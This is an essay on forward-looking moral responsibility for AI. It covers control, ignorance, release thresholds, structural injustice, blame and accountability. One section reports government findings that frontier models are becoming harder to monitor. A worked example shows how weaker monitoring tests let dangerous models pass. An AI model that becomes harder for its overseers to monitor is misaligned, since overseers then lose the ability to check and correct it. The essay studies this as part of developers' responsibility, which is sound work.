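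Goodin's supervisory duties include replacing a failing process, but van de Poel and Sand do not require someone to have an alternative in order to have control. A director who can find only one supplier of safe buses is still responsible for her passengers.

People can hand over a great deal of control and still meet the conditions for responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand discuss the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's paradox that people often have to give up control to gain it. A driver who lets software do the braking has less control over the pedal but perhaps more over whether she gets home safely. Responsibility depends on whether somebody can still tell when the software is failing and do something about it.

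With AI, the first condition is often the harder one to meet. A developer knows how to make a model refuse most requests for help with fraud, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the most capable systems will behave as intended. On these conditions, nobody may yet be able to be responsible for producing a safe version of such a system. But a developer that does not know how to make its system safe can still hold it back, so not knowing how is a poor excuse for producing an unsafe one.

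### Models that are harder to monitor

The second condition is also becoming harder to meet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as the degree to which people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. During AISI's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) reports their finding that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

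A developer that releases a model it cannot monitor has no better excuse than one that dismissed its monitoring staff, so its responsibility does not shrink along with its control. A hospital has a better excuse if it bought a system in good faith and an update then made the system harder to check. The hospital cannot repair the model, so it is responsible only for what it can still do, such as demanding evidence from the supplier or going back to the old system.

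Tollon (2022), in *Is AI a Problem for Forward Looking Moral Responsibility?*, examines the general form of the excuse. An obligation to make technology turn out well seems to require some control over the systems one creates and deploys. But some AI systems keep learning after release, and many are experimental. Their makers may have set a system's goals but be unable to control how it pursues them or to change its course. Nobody then seems to have an obligation regarding what the system does. This would be a gap in moral obligation, similar to the gap in blame that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described for learning machines in 2004.

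Tollon denies that the gap exists. He argues that assessing a technology involves both forecasting its consequences and interpreting what it means to the society that will use it, which he calls the hermeneutic part. Suppose a company makes a companion chatbot for lonely old people. It cannot foresee every conversation, or how ten years of them will affect somebody. But before release it can ask whether users will see the chatbot as a friend, and what it would mean for a society to leave this kind of care to a machine. So the makers still have an obligation even though they cannot fully grasp the consequences.

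This shows that the makers always have something to do, but not that doing it will keep anyone safe. A company could understand perfectly what its chatbot means to people and still miss a fault that makes it recommend a fatal dose of sleeping pills. A simpler reply to the supposed gap is that the makers control the release. If they know that a system will keep learning in ways they cannot correct, they can restrict what it can access, build in a way to stop it, or keep it in the laboratory.

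### Taking responsibility before one has control

So far, control has come before responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand think a person can also take responsibility before she has control. They distinguish this from being responsible, which depends on what others can fairly ask of her given the control she already has.

Van de Poel and Sand give the example of a woman who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. She cannot install traffic lights or lower the speed limit, so it would be unreasonable for anyone to tell her that street safety is her job rather than that of the council and its officials. But if they do nothing, she may decide to take it on herself and put up warning signs, organise the neighbours or stand for election to the council. Van de Poel and Sand think this is reasonable as long as she has grounds to believe that she can find a process that would work and gain enough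 control over it before too long. Once she has taken responsibility, she is also obliged to acquire the control she needs to meet it.

Much of the work on AI safety began with people taking responsibility for things they did not yet control. A new testing institute, for example, might commit itself to finding out whether frontier models are dangerous when it has six employees and no access to the models. If it could be responsible only for what it already controlled, it would have no reason to ask for access.

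Taking responsibility is like making a promise, and people can promise too much. The woman should not take responsibility for the traffic if she has no prospect of changing it, or if the campaign would leave her no time for her children. If she wins her seat, she will also be responsible for the council's budget and its care homes, which she may not have wanted. Van de Poel and Sand's larger example is geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. Its supporters hope to control global warming, but the attempt may create new risks that nobody can control. Trying to control those may create others, and at some point a risk may be plainly unacceptable.

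A company that builds very powerful AI to protect the world from dangerous AI is in much the same position as the geoengineers. The woman's position is different because she did not put the cars on the road. A developer that creates a danger and then announces that it is taking responsibility for it takes on very little new responsibility, because others could already hold it responsible for what it builds. If it has no good reason to expect that it can control the danger, its announcement is like a promise it cannot keep.

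Taking on a new responsibility is usually praiseworthy rather than required, but van de Poel and Sand think it can be obligatory. Whether it is depends on how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the agent has or could acquire unique abilities to deal with it, and how the agent is connected to it, for instance through past fault or official authority. A frontier developer is strongly connected to the dangers of its own models and knows things about them that no outsider does, so it would struggle to argue that research into controlling them is optional. A consumer who uses a chatbot to plan her holidays lacks both the connection and the abilities, and can leave the research to others.

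People sometimes accept a task before they have the means to do it. A diplomat might do so when her government asks her to settle the conflict in the Middle East. Van de Poel and Sand think the government can officially assign her the task, but that she has a moral responsibility for the result only once she accepts it. A minister who accepts the AI portfolio without the staff or legal powers it needs has therefore taken on a responsibility to ask for them.

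### Too early to know, too late to change

The other excuse is ignorance. In *The social control of technology*, the British historian of science David Collingridge (1980) described the basic difficulty, which he called the dilemma of control. Early in the life of a technology, people could still change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that new technologies are still changing shape, and that their effects become evident only as people build them into products, use them on a large scale and organise social and economic life around them. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is hard to change.

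Cars are a familiar example. In 1900 a city could have planned its streets for trams and bicycles at little cost, but nobody could have predicted what traffic would be like in 1960. By 1960 everyone knew, but half the city lived in suburbs reachable only by car.

AI can reach the second stage quickly. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar notes that the research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, new methods of predicting what people would click on could go from a conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. A company can now use an ordinary update to add a new model to software that people already have. It can withdraw a model the same way, so correction is easier than it was with roads, as long as customers can still manage without the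 model.

Collingridge wanted people to prefer technologies that they could still correct cheaply after discovering a mistake, and he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Suppose a town council is buying an AI system to handle housing applications, and there is a 10% chance that it will turn out to be seriously unfair. Going back will cost £5 million if the council has dismissed its housing officers, but only £500,000 if it spends £200,000 on keeping a few of them in practice. That £200,000 reduces the expected cost of going back by £450,000, from £500,000 to £50,000. The council can make this choice without knowing what will go wrong, or even what kind of unfairness to look for.

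This advice fits forward-looking responsibility well, because following it preserves the ability to carry out the supervisory duties. It does not help with harms that are irreversible the first time they happen, so somebody has to try to foresee those.

### When "if" turns into "then"

Trying to foresee a technology's effects has its own dangers. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised ethicists who were debating what nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, might do to human beings. He found that many of their arguments misled readers in the same way. They began with a remote possibility, introduced by "if", and ended with a consequence that seemed to demand action now, by which point the reader had forgotten that the consequence was conditional.

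Nordmann's clearest example is research into ageing. If people could ever conquer ageing, it would be fair to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But this question turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. Nordmann also objected that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people should not waste on implausible futures while present technologies need their attention.

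Arguments about AI are open to the same mistake. Even if it is true that "If AI could kill everyone, we would have to do whatever it took to prevent that", it does not follow that people have to do whatever it takes today. That depends on how likely the danger is and whether a given measure would reduce it. Nordmann contrasted such arguments with the claim that the Netherlands would be under water within decades if global warming continued. That claim led people to ask whether the trend would continue and how they could stop it, which are questions about the present.

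But we can keep the "if" in view and still take improbable futures seriously. A 1% chance of losing a thousand lives is as bad in expectation as the certain loss of ten. It is also hard to know which futures are incredible. In 2007, one of Nordmann's own examples of a premature worry was that machine intelligence might lead to ever greater machine agency, so that the criminal law would have to change. The law may still not have to change in the way those writers imagined, but developers now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so it would have been useful to think in 2007 about who should answer for them.

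### Clueless about the long run

A more radical objection is that nobody can see far enough ahead for foresight to guide their actions. In a 2000 paper, the British philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a woman's life. This seems a good deed, but the woman turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Most consequences of any action lie in the distant future, where nobody can foresee them. Lenman concluded that consequentialism, which judges actions by their consequences, cannot tell people what to do.

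The problem extends beyond lives and deaths. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves considers a woman who stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road. She delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them conceive different children as a result, whose lives have effects for thousands of years. These effects do not fade away, and we cannot expect them to cancel out. If an action has *n* independent later effects, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, the average size of their total grows with the square root of *n*. For 10,000 effects it is about 80 units, far more than the one unit of good done to the old lady.

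Greaves thinks this sort of ignorance is harmless when making decisions. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might leaving her on the kerb, and we have no more reason to expect one than the other. If we give the two possibilities equal probability, they cancel out when we compare the expected value of the two actions, leaving only the foreseeable effects. This argument relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours neither.

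Lenman rejected the principle of indifference, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. If I know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the principle seems to give a probability of one half that it is red, because it is either red or not red. But if I list ten possible colours, it gives one tenth. Greaves replies that a restricted version must be right, since doctors and scientists reason this way all the time, even though nobody has yet worked out exactly how to restrict it.

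She is less confident about what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons to think that one action will have better long-run effects and real reasons to think the opposite, but no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also affects population size, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether that effect is good in the long run. The principle of indifference does not apply because the opposing arguments are not symmetrical.

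People making decisions about AI often cannot tell whether the overall effect will be good or bad. Suppose a company finds a way to make its models more reliable. Publishing the method would help other companies make safer models, but it would also make those models more useful and so speed up the race. Say that publication does 10 units of good if the first effect is larger and 10 units of harm if the second is. If the probability that it does good is *q*, the expected value of publishing is 20*q* − 10. The evidence might support any value of *q* between 0.3 and 0.7, so the expected value could be anywhere from −4 to +4.

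Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should keep the whole range of probabilities rather than settle on one. It is then unclear what they may do. On a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so the company may either publish or not. On a restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range, so neither option is permissible, although the company must take one of them. The liberal rule is easier to accept, but it gives no guidance on the choice.

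Philosophers disagree about how far the problem extends. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between the simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness worse than she thinks. Joanna Burch-Brown, in *Clues for consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that Lenman is too pessimistic. Even if nobody can predict how a single action will turn out, certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and people can follow strategies based on them. Keeping decisions reversible is plausibly one such strategy for AI.

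Cluelessness about long-run effects undermines some responsibilities more than others. It is a serious problem for anyone who claims to be responsible for the best possible long-run future. It matters much less for a developer that must ensure its model does not help anyone make a biological weapon this year. Responsibilities for safety and democracy fall somewhere in between. Nobody knows what free people in 2150 will do with their freedom, but one reason to leave them free is that they will know things about their situation that nobody knows now.

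### Looking as far as the horizon

Lazar defends looking ahead, within limits. He calls his approach anticipatory ethics, which means identifying the ethical problems of a new technology early enough to influence its design. He accepts that such work has a poor record. Some writers expected synthetic text and pictures to destroy democracy by themselves, and others expected the internet to confine everyone to echo chambers. They mistakenly predicted the outcome from the technology alone, ignoring how laws, businesses and habits would affect its use.

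His remedy is to give up overall predictions and look for particular hazards and opportunities. He also limits the inquiry to what he calls the technological horizon, which covers the futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know today about AI and the society that will use it. An ethicist working within this horizon considers a plausible extension of present systems, assumes that society stays roughly the same, and asks which of the system's features would make bad or good outcomes more likely.

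Lazar's main example is AI agents. In April 2025, he thought they might stall for years because they were unreliable, become as good with a computer as a competent person, or surpass people. An ethicist could study each case without predicting which would happen. For instance, a few large platform companies dominate the digital economy, so agents could concentrate power further. Designers and lawmakers can work to reduce that risk. Agents have since gone well beyond the first case. Taylor and colleagues describe frontier systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy, so anyone who studied these cases in 2025 now has some use for that work.

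This meets much of Nordmann's complaint, since the "if" stays in place and the work concerns systems that somebody could still change. Lazar also gives an example of success. Researchers warned early that machine learning would discriminate against minorities if companies used it carelessly, and they proposed remedies. He credits them with keeping the harm smaller than readers of their work might have feared. That is plausible but hard to verify, because the harm would also be small if the warnings had been exaggerated.

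It is harder to say whether the horizon includes what Lazar calls transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society and have capabilities that are hard to imagine in detail. Lazar thinks it probably does, for three reasons. Transformative AI will probably resemble present systems in its design, be built by the companies now at the frontier, and arrive while society still looks broadly familiar. If so, people can prepare something like emergency procedures now instead of waiting for evidence. These may be out of date by the time they matter, but people can adapt them at short notice when they know more.

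They can also criticize a company's stated plans without forecasting the results. Lazar thinks a developer is already putting democracy at risk if it promises a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, but has never considered how citizens would control it.

His three reasons are all open to doubt, and the third is the weakest. The more AI changes society before transformative AI arrives, the less we can learn from today's society about the one it will arrive in. That is a reason to revise the procedures often, as a supervisor would, rather than to do without them.

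### Recklessness, negligence and the cost of being wrong

Once people can look ahead to some extent, we can say when ignorance is an excuse. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between recklessness and negligence. People are reckless if they knowingly impose an unjustified risk on others, and negligent if they do not know about the risk but should have known. An ambulance driver who goes through a red light takes a risk knowingly, but is not reckless if the patient would otherwise die.

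The responsibility to avoid recklessness is a responsibility to act on what one knows. A developer is reckless if its testers report that the filter against misuse does not work and it releases the model anyway to meet a deadline. Avoiding negligence also requires finding out about possible harms, so a developer that never tested the filter is negligent. Engineers who designed recommender algorithms to keep people on a website, without asking how the algorithms might affect public debate, may have been negligent too.

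How much someone should have known is a matter of degree. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that AI developers are responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses, whether or not they foresaw or intended them. They imagine a machine that kills a random person if I happen to take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If I have never heard of the machine, I am not to blame for the death. But if I throw a rock at someone's head, I am to blame even if I refuse to think about where it will land.

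Trusilo and Danks are mainly concerned with civilian AI that ends up in wars. Palantir, for example, demonstrated a battlefield assistant built on an open-source language model that nobody seems to have designed for fighting. Trusilo and Danks think such uses are now so common that any developer can foresee them. They conclude that a developer starts with some responsibility but can reduce it, perhaps to nothing, by taking steps to make the harmful use less likely. They suggest testing a model's capabilities from several points of view, watermarking its weights so that others can trace it, and monitoring and reporting its use in conflicts.

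They do not define "reasonably", which matters more for harder cases than for their own example. Only experts may be able to judge whether a particular failure was foreseeable, and the experts who know most about it often work for the company that has to answer for it. Developers could partly remedy this by writing down, before release, what they think could go wrong and how they have checked for it. Outsiders could then much more easily distinguish a developer that looked carefully and missed something from one that did not look.

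Douglas's own argument, in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), is about what experts tell other people. She argues that scientists who make an empirical claim must weigh the foreseeable consequences of being wrong. Whether masks slow the spread of a virus is a factual question, but the evidence is never complete, so a scientist has to decide when it is good enough to say yes. A mistaken yes and a mistaken no would harm people in different ways. The worse the consequences of a mistake, the more evidence the scientist should require before risking it.

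The obvious objection, that experts should report the probabilities and leave the weighing to whoever has to decide, succeeds only in part. Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher, argued along these lines in 1956. The approach is attractive in a democracy because it would keep the experts' values out of the matter. But to state that the probability of harm is 1%, an expert must already have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough, that the tests were the right ones, and that it was time to stop testing. Her employer or the public can decide how much risk to accept, but they cannot make all the decisions about evidence and testing for her.

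### How safe is safe enough to release?

A simple calculation shows how the cost of an error affects the evidence a developer needs. Suppose that releasing a model gains *B* if it is safe and loses *L* if it is not, while holding it back gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the chance of harm, the expected value of releasing it is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. This is positive only if *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). With a gain of 1, the limits are as follows:

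| Loss if the model is unsafe | Release only if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

A developer that is 98% sure of its model should not release it when the loss is 99. Being fairly confident is enough for a program that suggests recipes, but not for one that might help someone attack a power station.

The rule also shows why monitoring matters. Suppose 10% of models like this one are dangerous, and a test passes every safe model and catches 95% of the dangerous ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.55%, which is below the 1% limit, so the developer may release it. If models become harder to monitor and the test catches only 80% of dangerous ones, the chance after a pass is about 2.2%, more than twice the limit. The model and the test result look the same in both cases. To stay within the limit,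 the test must catch about 91% of dangerous models, and the developer must have good reason to believe that it does.

The rule leaves out who gains and who loses. If the developer receives the whole gain of 1 but would go bankrupt after losing 9, its own limit is 10% rather than 1%, so it will want to release models that are far too dangerous for everybody else. Adding up gains and losses also ignores consent. People who will never use the model may still bear the risk, and they can object even if the total is positive.

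The rule also compares releasing the model now with never releasing it, although the developer could wait. With a loss of 99 and a chance of harm of 0.5%, releasing now has an expected value of 0.5. If another month of testing would use up a tenth of the gain but show for certain whether the model is safe, waiting has an expected value of about 0.9. The developer should then wait, even though the model is well within the limit.

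The risk also grows with repeated releases. A hundred independent releases, each with a 1% chance of harm, have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. If people can recover from the harm, the gains from the other releases may make up for it, but after human extinction nobody would be left to benefit from those gains. Putting a larger loss into the rule does not solve the problem. If *L* is a billion times *B*, the limit on the probability of harm is about one in a billion, and no test could ever show that a model meets it. The rule would then forbid any model about which somebody could tell a frightening story, which was Nordmann's complaint. Avoiding this requires judging which stories should be given a probability at all.

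Finally, the rule needs a single figure for *p*, but the evidence may support anything from 0.2% to 5%. In that case the rule cannot settle whether to release the model, and picking the most convenient figure would be close to recklessness. The developer could run more tests to narrow the range. It could also follow Collingridge's advice and release the model to a few thousand users on its own servers, where it can monitor the effects and switch the model off.

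## Does responsibility mean anything without blame or penalties?

If a developer ought to run more tests before releasing a model but doesn't, and nobody holds this against the company afterwards, it is hard to see what its responsibility amounted to. Yet Iris Marion Young thought that, for many large social problems, people should accept responsibility for the future without anyone blaming them for the past. Her view matters for AI because many people have a small part in how it develops, and few of them do anything plainly wrong.

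### Harm without a culprit

*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) describes Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping centre. Her landlord sells the building to a company that will turn it into expensive apartments. Homes near her work cost too much, and the waiting list for a housing subsidy is about two years long. She spends her savings on a car so that she can rent a cheaper flat a 45-minute drive away. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent, which she no longer has, so she may become homeless.

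Young calls this a structural injustice, meaning a harm that results from social processes in which many people take part, mostly by following accepted rules. The landlord was entitled to sell. Well-paid professionals who wanted to live in the city centre gave investors a reason to convert old buildings, but none of them evicted Sandy. AI could cause harm in the same way. Suppose the readers of a local newspaper start asking a chatbot for the news instead. Advertisers follow the readers, the owner closes the paper to stop losing money, and nobody reports on the town council any more. Everyone has behaved normally, but the town has lost reporting it needs to govern itself.

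Under what Young calls the liability model, people look for whoever voluntarily caused a harm, and then blame them, punish them or make them pay. She includes strict liability, under which someone may have to pay without being at fault. She contrasts this with what she called "political responsibility" in 2003 and the "social connection model" in a paper for a congress on law and philosophy (Young, 2005). The two differ in five ways:

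| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Particular agents, and finding them usually clears everyone else | Everyone whose actions contribute, often including the victims |
| What is wrong? | Somebody departed from acceptable conduct | Normal, accepted conduct produces the harm |
| Which way does it look? | Mainly back, to punish or compensate | Mainly forward, to change the process |
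| What must people do? | Something fairly definite, such as paying damages | Whatever they judge will help |
| How do they do it? | Separately | By organising with others |

Young's main complaint about relying on liability alone is that liability takes ordinary conduct as its standard. A court can ask how far Sandy's landlord departed from what landlords normally do, but it cannot easily find fault with those normal practices, which cause most of Sandy's trouble.

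She also thought blame has bad effects. People who feel accused tend to accuse someone else or make excuses, and the resentment divides those who need to work together on a remedy. But she did not want to abolish blame. Landlords who let their buildings fall apart deserve blame and punishment, and so do banks that refuse to lend in whole neighbourhoods. She argued that punishing all of them would still leave the city short of affordable homes.

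One objection is that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young replied that people should give priority to the gravest injustices, especially widespread and lasting violations of basic rights, and then consider their own power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

### A responsibility to raise problems

Buddeberg applies Young's model to AI and combines it with the work of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Apel thought that all people, simply as members of a community that communicates, share a responsibility for discovering common problems, discussing and solving them, and making sure each task is assigned to somebody. This shared responsibility comes before the duties of any particular job. A safety inspector, for example, has duties because other people noticed a danger, argued about it and created her post.

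Apel's idea fills a gap in Young's account. Sandy's problem is easy to see once somebody describes it, but many effects of AI are not, and the people who notice them first may have no official role. A teacher who finds that her pupils can no longer write an argument without a chatbot has no authority over AI policy. On Apel's view, she is still responsible for raising the matter, and others are responsible for listening and finding out whether it is happening elsewhere.

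Buddeberg thinks anyone affected by an action may ask for a justification, or somebody may ask on their behalf. No single authority has the exclusive right to ask. This sets a demanding standard for the common proposal to keep a "human in the loop", a person who approves an AI system's decisions. An official who approves decisions about disability benefits would have to understand how the system reached them, know the relevant law and moral considerations, and have enough time to disagree. If nobody can explain a decision, the official can at most explain why her office uses the system.

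Buddeberg recognises a practical weakness in the discussion she wants. Much of it takes place on platforms owned by the companies it concerns, and these companies also have the money to influence politicians. Users seldom know how much human labour goes into an AI system, partly because companies hide it, so they do not know what to ask about. She accepts that the political climate is discouraging, but denies that the duty to oppose injustice depends mainly on the chance of success. Collective action can at least stop an injustice from growing and keep people aware of it.

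That is a fair reason to keep talking. But a company can hold consultations for years, change nothing, and still claim to have met its responsibility to discuss problems. Buddeberg therefore looks to trade unions and legislation as well as debate. Following Muldoon, Graham and Cant, she thinks pressure works best when organised workers and effective laws support each other.

### When the time for acting has passed

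Suppose that in 2027 a large AI company shares responsibility for setting up a public register of AI accidents, but does nothing. In 2030 a patient dies because a hospital repeats an error that another hospital made two years earlier and that a register would have revealed. According to the social connection model, the company is responsible in 2030 for helping to set up a register. It seems natural to add that the company should already have done so.

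The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum made this objection in her foreword to Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice*. She argued that if a person ought to take up a responsibility and lets the time for it pass, "she is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility". Young could not reply because she had died in 2006, leaving the book unfinished. According to Risse's review, Young's husband reports that the published text is essentially what was on her computer in 2005.

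Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, take the objection further, arguing that if past failures do not count, the model is unfair as well as inconsistent over time. Two AI companies, for example, might each start with 100 and later have to share the cost of a register, which is 30. If one has wasted 80 on a failed advertising campaign and they divide the cost according to what each can afford, the prudent company pays 25 and the wasteful one pays 5. Had both been prudent, each would have paid 15, so the prudent company pays an extra 10 because of the other's waste.

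Another problem is that a company that expects its failures to be forgiven in 2030 has less reason to spend money preventing them in 2027. This should concern even someone who cares only about the future, because never holding failures against people will produce more failures.

Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, defends Young against the charge of inconsistency. Smyth suggests that Young's "responsible" works similarly to "tomorrow" and only ever refers to what people should do from now on. "Tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday without contradiction, because "tomorrow" refers to a different day each time. This reading would make the concept coherent, but it would not resolve the complaints about fairness and incentives.

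Smyth's own criticism is that human beings could not use a concept of responsibility without blame. Young held that people "can and should be criticized for not taking action", but not blamed. Smyth thinks criticism and blame are socially and psychologically the same, so someone who had just faced heavy moral criticism would not be comforted to hear that nobody was blaming her. If we told homeowners in Sandy's city that they had helped to cause her situation but were not to blame, they would probably feel guilty anyway. Smyth adds that compassion itself leads to guilt when people fail to help, and cites a study in which nurses prone to this kind of guilt were more vulnerable to burnout.

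Smyth is probably right about many private conversations, but the claim is less convincing for institutions, which can be designed to separate criticism from punishment. An accident investigator can list everything an airline did wrong and leave decisions about penalties to someone else. The airline's staff may still feel accused, but they know what consequences the report can have for them.

### Powerful bystanders

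Barry and Ferracioli also doubt that the liability model leaves out as much as Young thought. She assumed that people are liable only if the harm would have been smaller, or would not have happened, without their actions. Courts often reject that test, as van de Poel and Sand do for the poisoned lake. For example, if Alice and Helen each light a fire that would have burned down Tony's house on its own, and the two fires join, both are liable. Liability need not imply blame, so a government could make every company that profits from a harmful AI market help pay to repair the damage.

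They add that particular people caused some supposedly structural harms. Politicians decided how much to spend on public housing in Sandy's city, and could have chosen differently. McKeown (2022), in *Responsibility*, makes a similar criticism from a position closer to Young's. She thinks Young was right about ordinary individuals but left out the states and multinational corporations that could often change an unjust structure and do not. Some of them maintain it, such as clothing companies that lobby for lax regulation because they profit from poor working conditions.

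The same distinction is useful for AI. A reader who gives up the local newspaper for a chatbot does not want to weaken local democracy and could not save the paper alone. A company would be in a very different position if it knew its product was closing newspapers, could afford to pay them for their reporting, and lobbied against a law requiring it to do so. Calling both "participants in a structure" would be accurate, but it would understate the company's responsibility.

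In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown argues that individuals are still responsible for justice, and that this responsibility involves taking part in global civil society, the campaigns and organisations that work across borders. She also defends Young against the charge of vagueness, arguing that it is often impossible to trace the source of a bad outcome or predict what an action will add to it. This excuses some vagueness about what a consumer should do, but less about what a company should do when it has a department that studies the effects of its products.

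### A clean slate in health care

Medicine offers a test of whether institutions can ignore the past. Eli Feiring proposed that hospitals should not give patients lower priority because of how they have lived. She argued that nobody can reliably tell how much of an unhealthy life was chosen, and that trying to find out is intrusive and humiliating. Hospitals should instead ask these patients to sign a contract promising to change habits that would make treatment less effective. Those who refused would move down the waiting list.

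Albertsen (2015), in *Feiring's concept of forward-looking responsibility*, calls this a dead end. One objection is that it draws an arbitrary line between past and future. Suppose a town warns its residents that it is moving hazardous waste, but a man climbs the fence to look and falls ill. He promises to stay away, then climbs the fence again and falls ill again. On Feiring's account, only the second illness counts against him, although he had the same warning and the same choice both times.

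The other objection concerns patients who sign the contract and then fail to change. Feiring would let this weaken their claim to later treatment. But when a patient falls ill again, the behaviour he promised to change is in the past, and if a doctor cannot tell whether his drinking was a free choice before his operation, she cannot tell afterwards either. She must either put him through the humiliating inquiry that the contract was meant to avoid or risk punishing him for something he could not help.

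A regulator that forgave an AI company's earlier accidents in return for new safety commitments would face the same question after another accident, because it would have to ask whether the company had tried to keep those commitments. However, Feiring's reasons for avoiding such inquiries are much weaker for companies than for patients. Inspecting a company's test records may embarrass its managers, but it does not invade anyone's private life, and the regulator can require the company to record what it chose and why. A contract can also change what is fair, because it settles beforehand what each side may expect. Albertsen answers that hospitals could then offer one to every healthy adult. That would be oppressive for people, but airline licences already work in roughly this way.

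### If everyone is responsible, does anyone feel it?

Another problem with shared responsibility is that each person may leave it to the others. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Millions of people hear about a danger from AI, and it is much less obvious than a seizure.

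Young identified four ways people avoid responsibilities of this kind. They treat social forces as beyond anyone's control, deny any connection to the harm, say they have more immediate duties to family and friends, or regard the matter as somebody else's job. Any of these excuses can be true for a particular person, which makes them hard to refute one at a time.

Blame sometimes helps. Barry and Ferracioli point out that campaigners against sweatshops mobilised ordinary shoppers by blaming Nike. Shoppers felt involved because they were wearing the shoes, and they didn't conclude that the company's guilt excused them. Severe poverty with no obvious culprit gets less attention. If this is right, Young was wrong to expect that blaming a few would generally make everyone else feel absolved. It also suggests a danger that AI policy will focus on problems with a recognisable villain when others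 may be more serious.

Apel's account suggests a different remedy. Part of sharing a responsibility is making sure that particular people are given particular tasks. Towns hire lifeguards, for example, because swimmers can't be relied on to watch out for one another. In the accident register example, a named agency might keep the register, and named companies might have to report to it. Everyone else would still have a smaller responsibility to notice if the arrangement stopped working.

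### Two routes to accountability

Once somebody has a definite responsibility, we can say what follows if she neglects it. According to Van de Poel, a person can become accountable for a harm either by failing to discharge a forward-looking responsibility to prevent it or by breaking a duty and thereby causing it. In both cases, she must have the capacity to act responsibly, have a suitable causal connection to the harm, and have done something wrong.

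Suppose an AI company is responsible for preventing fraudsters from using its model, and also has a legal duty to keep records of use for six months. It stops monitoring for fraud and deletes its records after a week, and criminals use the model to defraud pensioners. To hold the company accountable for the fraud because it broke its record-keeping duty, the pensioners would have to show that deleting the records caused the fraud, which it probably did not. It is easier to hold the company accountable on the basis of its responsibility to prevent fraud, because it neglected that responsibility and the fraud happened. For van de Poel, that is enough to demand an explanation, even if nobody can prove that monitoring would have caught the criminals.

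The company may be accountable without being to blame, like the man whose seizure made him slap someone. The usual excuses are ignorance and compulsion. The company might have an excuse if a hacker had disabled its monitoring in a way no reasonable check would have revealed, but not if it had cut the monitoring to save money.

This answers Nussbaum's objection while keeping what is right in Young's view. People who neglect a responsibility still have to answer for it after the time for acting has passed. But others can ask them to explain themselves before deciding whether they are to blame, so the request need not begin with an accusation. Most ordinary participants in a structure will also have little to answer for, since they were only ever responsible for doing a small part, while the powerful agents that concern McKeown will have much more.

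People may blame themselves for a disaster even when they did nothing wrong and others should not blame them. Van de Poel discusses a television interview with Leslie Robertson, a structural engineer who worked on the Twin Towers. Robertson begins to nod as he asks himself whether he feels guilty about their collapse, but his spoken answer does not accept blame. Van de Poel suggests that Robertson may be answering two different questions. His nod may concern whether he takes the blame, and his words whether it would be right for others to blame him.

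### Blame and learning

A company can avoid some blame by not finding out what is wrong with its product. Van de Poel and Sand's *Varieties of responsibility* (2018) considers how holding innovators responsible for product failures can make them less willing to learn about defects and to take responsibility for the future.

Suppose an engineer discovers a fault in a model already in use. Reporting it will cost her company 10 in fines and lost sales. If the company stays quiet, it has a 20% chance of being found out, which would cost it 30. The expected cost of silence is only 6, so a company that considers only these costs will stay quiet. A regulator can change this by reducing the cost of an honest report to, say, 3, or by raising the penalty for concealment above 50.

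Lower penalties for reported faults may also make companies less careful to avoid faults, so leniency needs limits. American aviation has long had such limits. Pilots who report an inadvertent mistake within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the scheme does not protect deliberate violations or crimes.

Van de Poel and Sand think the conflict is avoidable because different kinds of responsibility have different functions. They consider accountability, responsibility as a virtue and a willingness to take responsibility crucial for innovation. An AI company that publishes an embarrassing failure so that its competitors can avoid it may be doing more than it is obliged to. Punishing it as though someone else had exposed the failure would discourage other companies from doing the same.

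### From a broad responsibility to duties that courts can enforce

Both of Van de Poel's routes to accountability begin with a harm, so neither applies to a company that neglects safety but, by luck, harms nobody. Lawmakers can hold such a company accountable by turning parts of its responsibility into legal duties that it can breach without anyone getting hurt.

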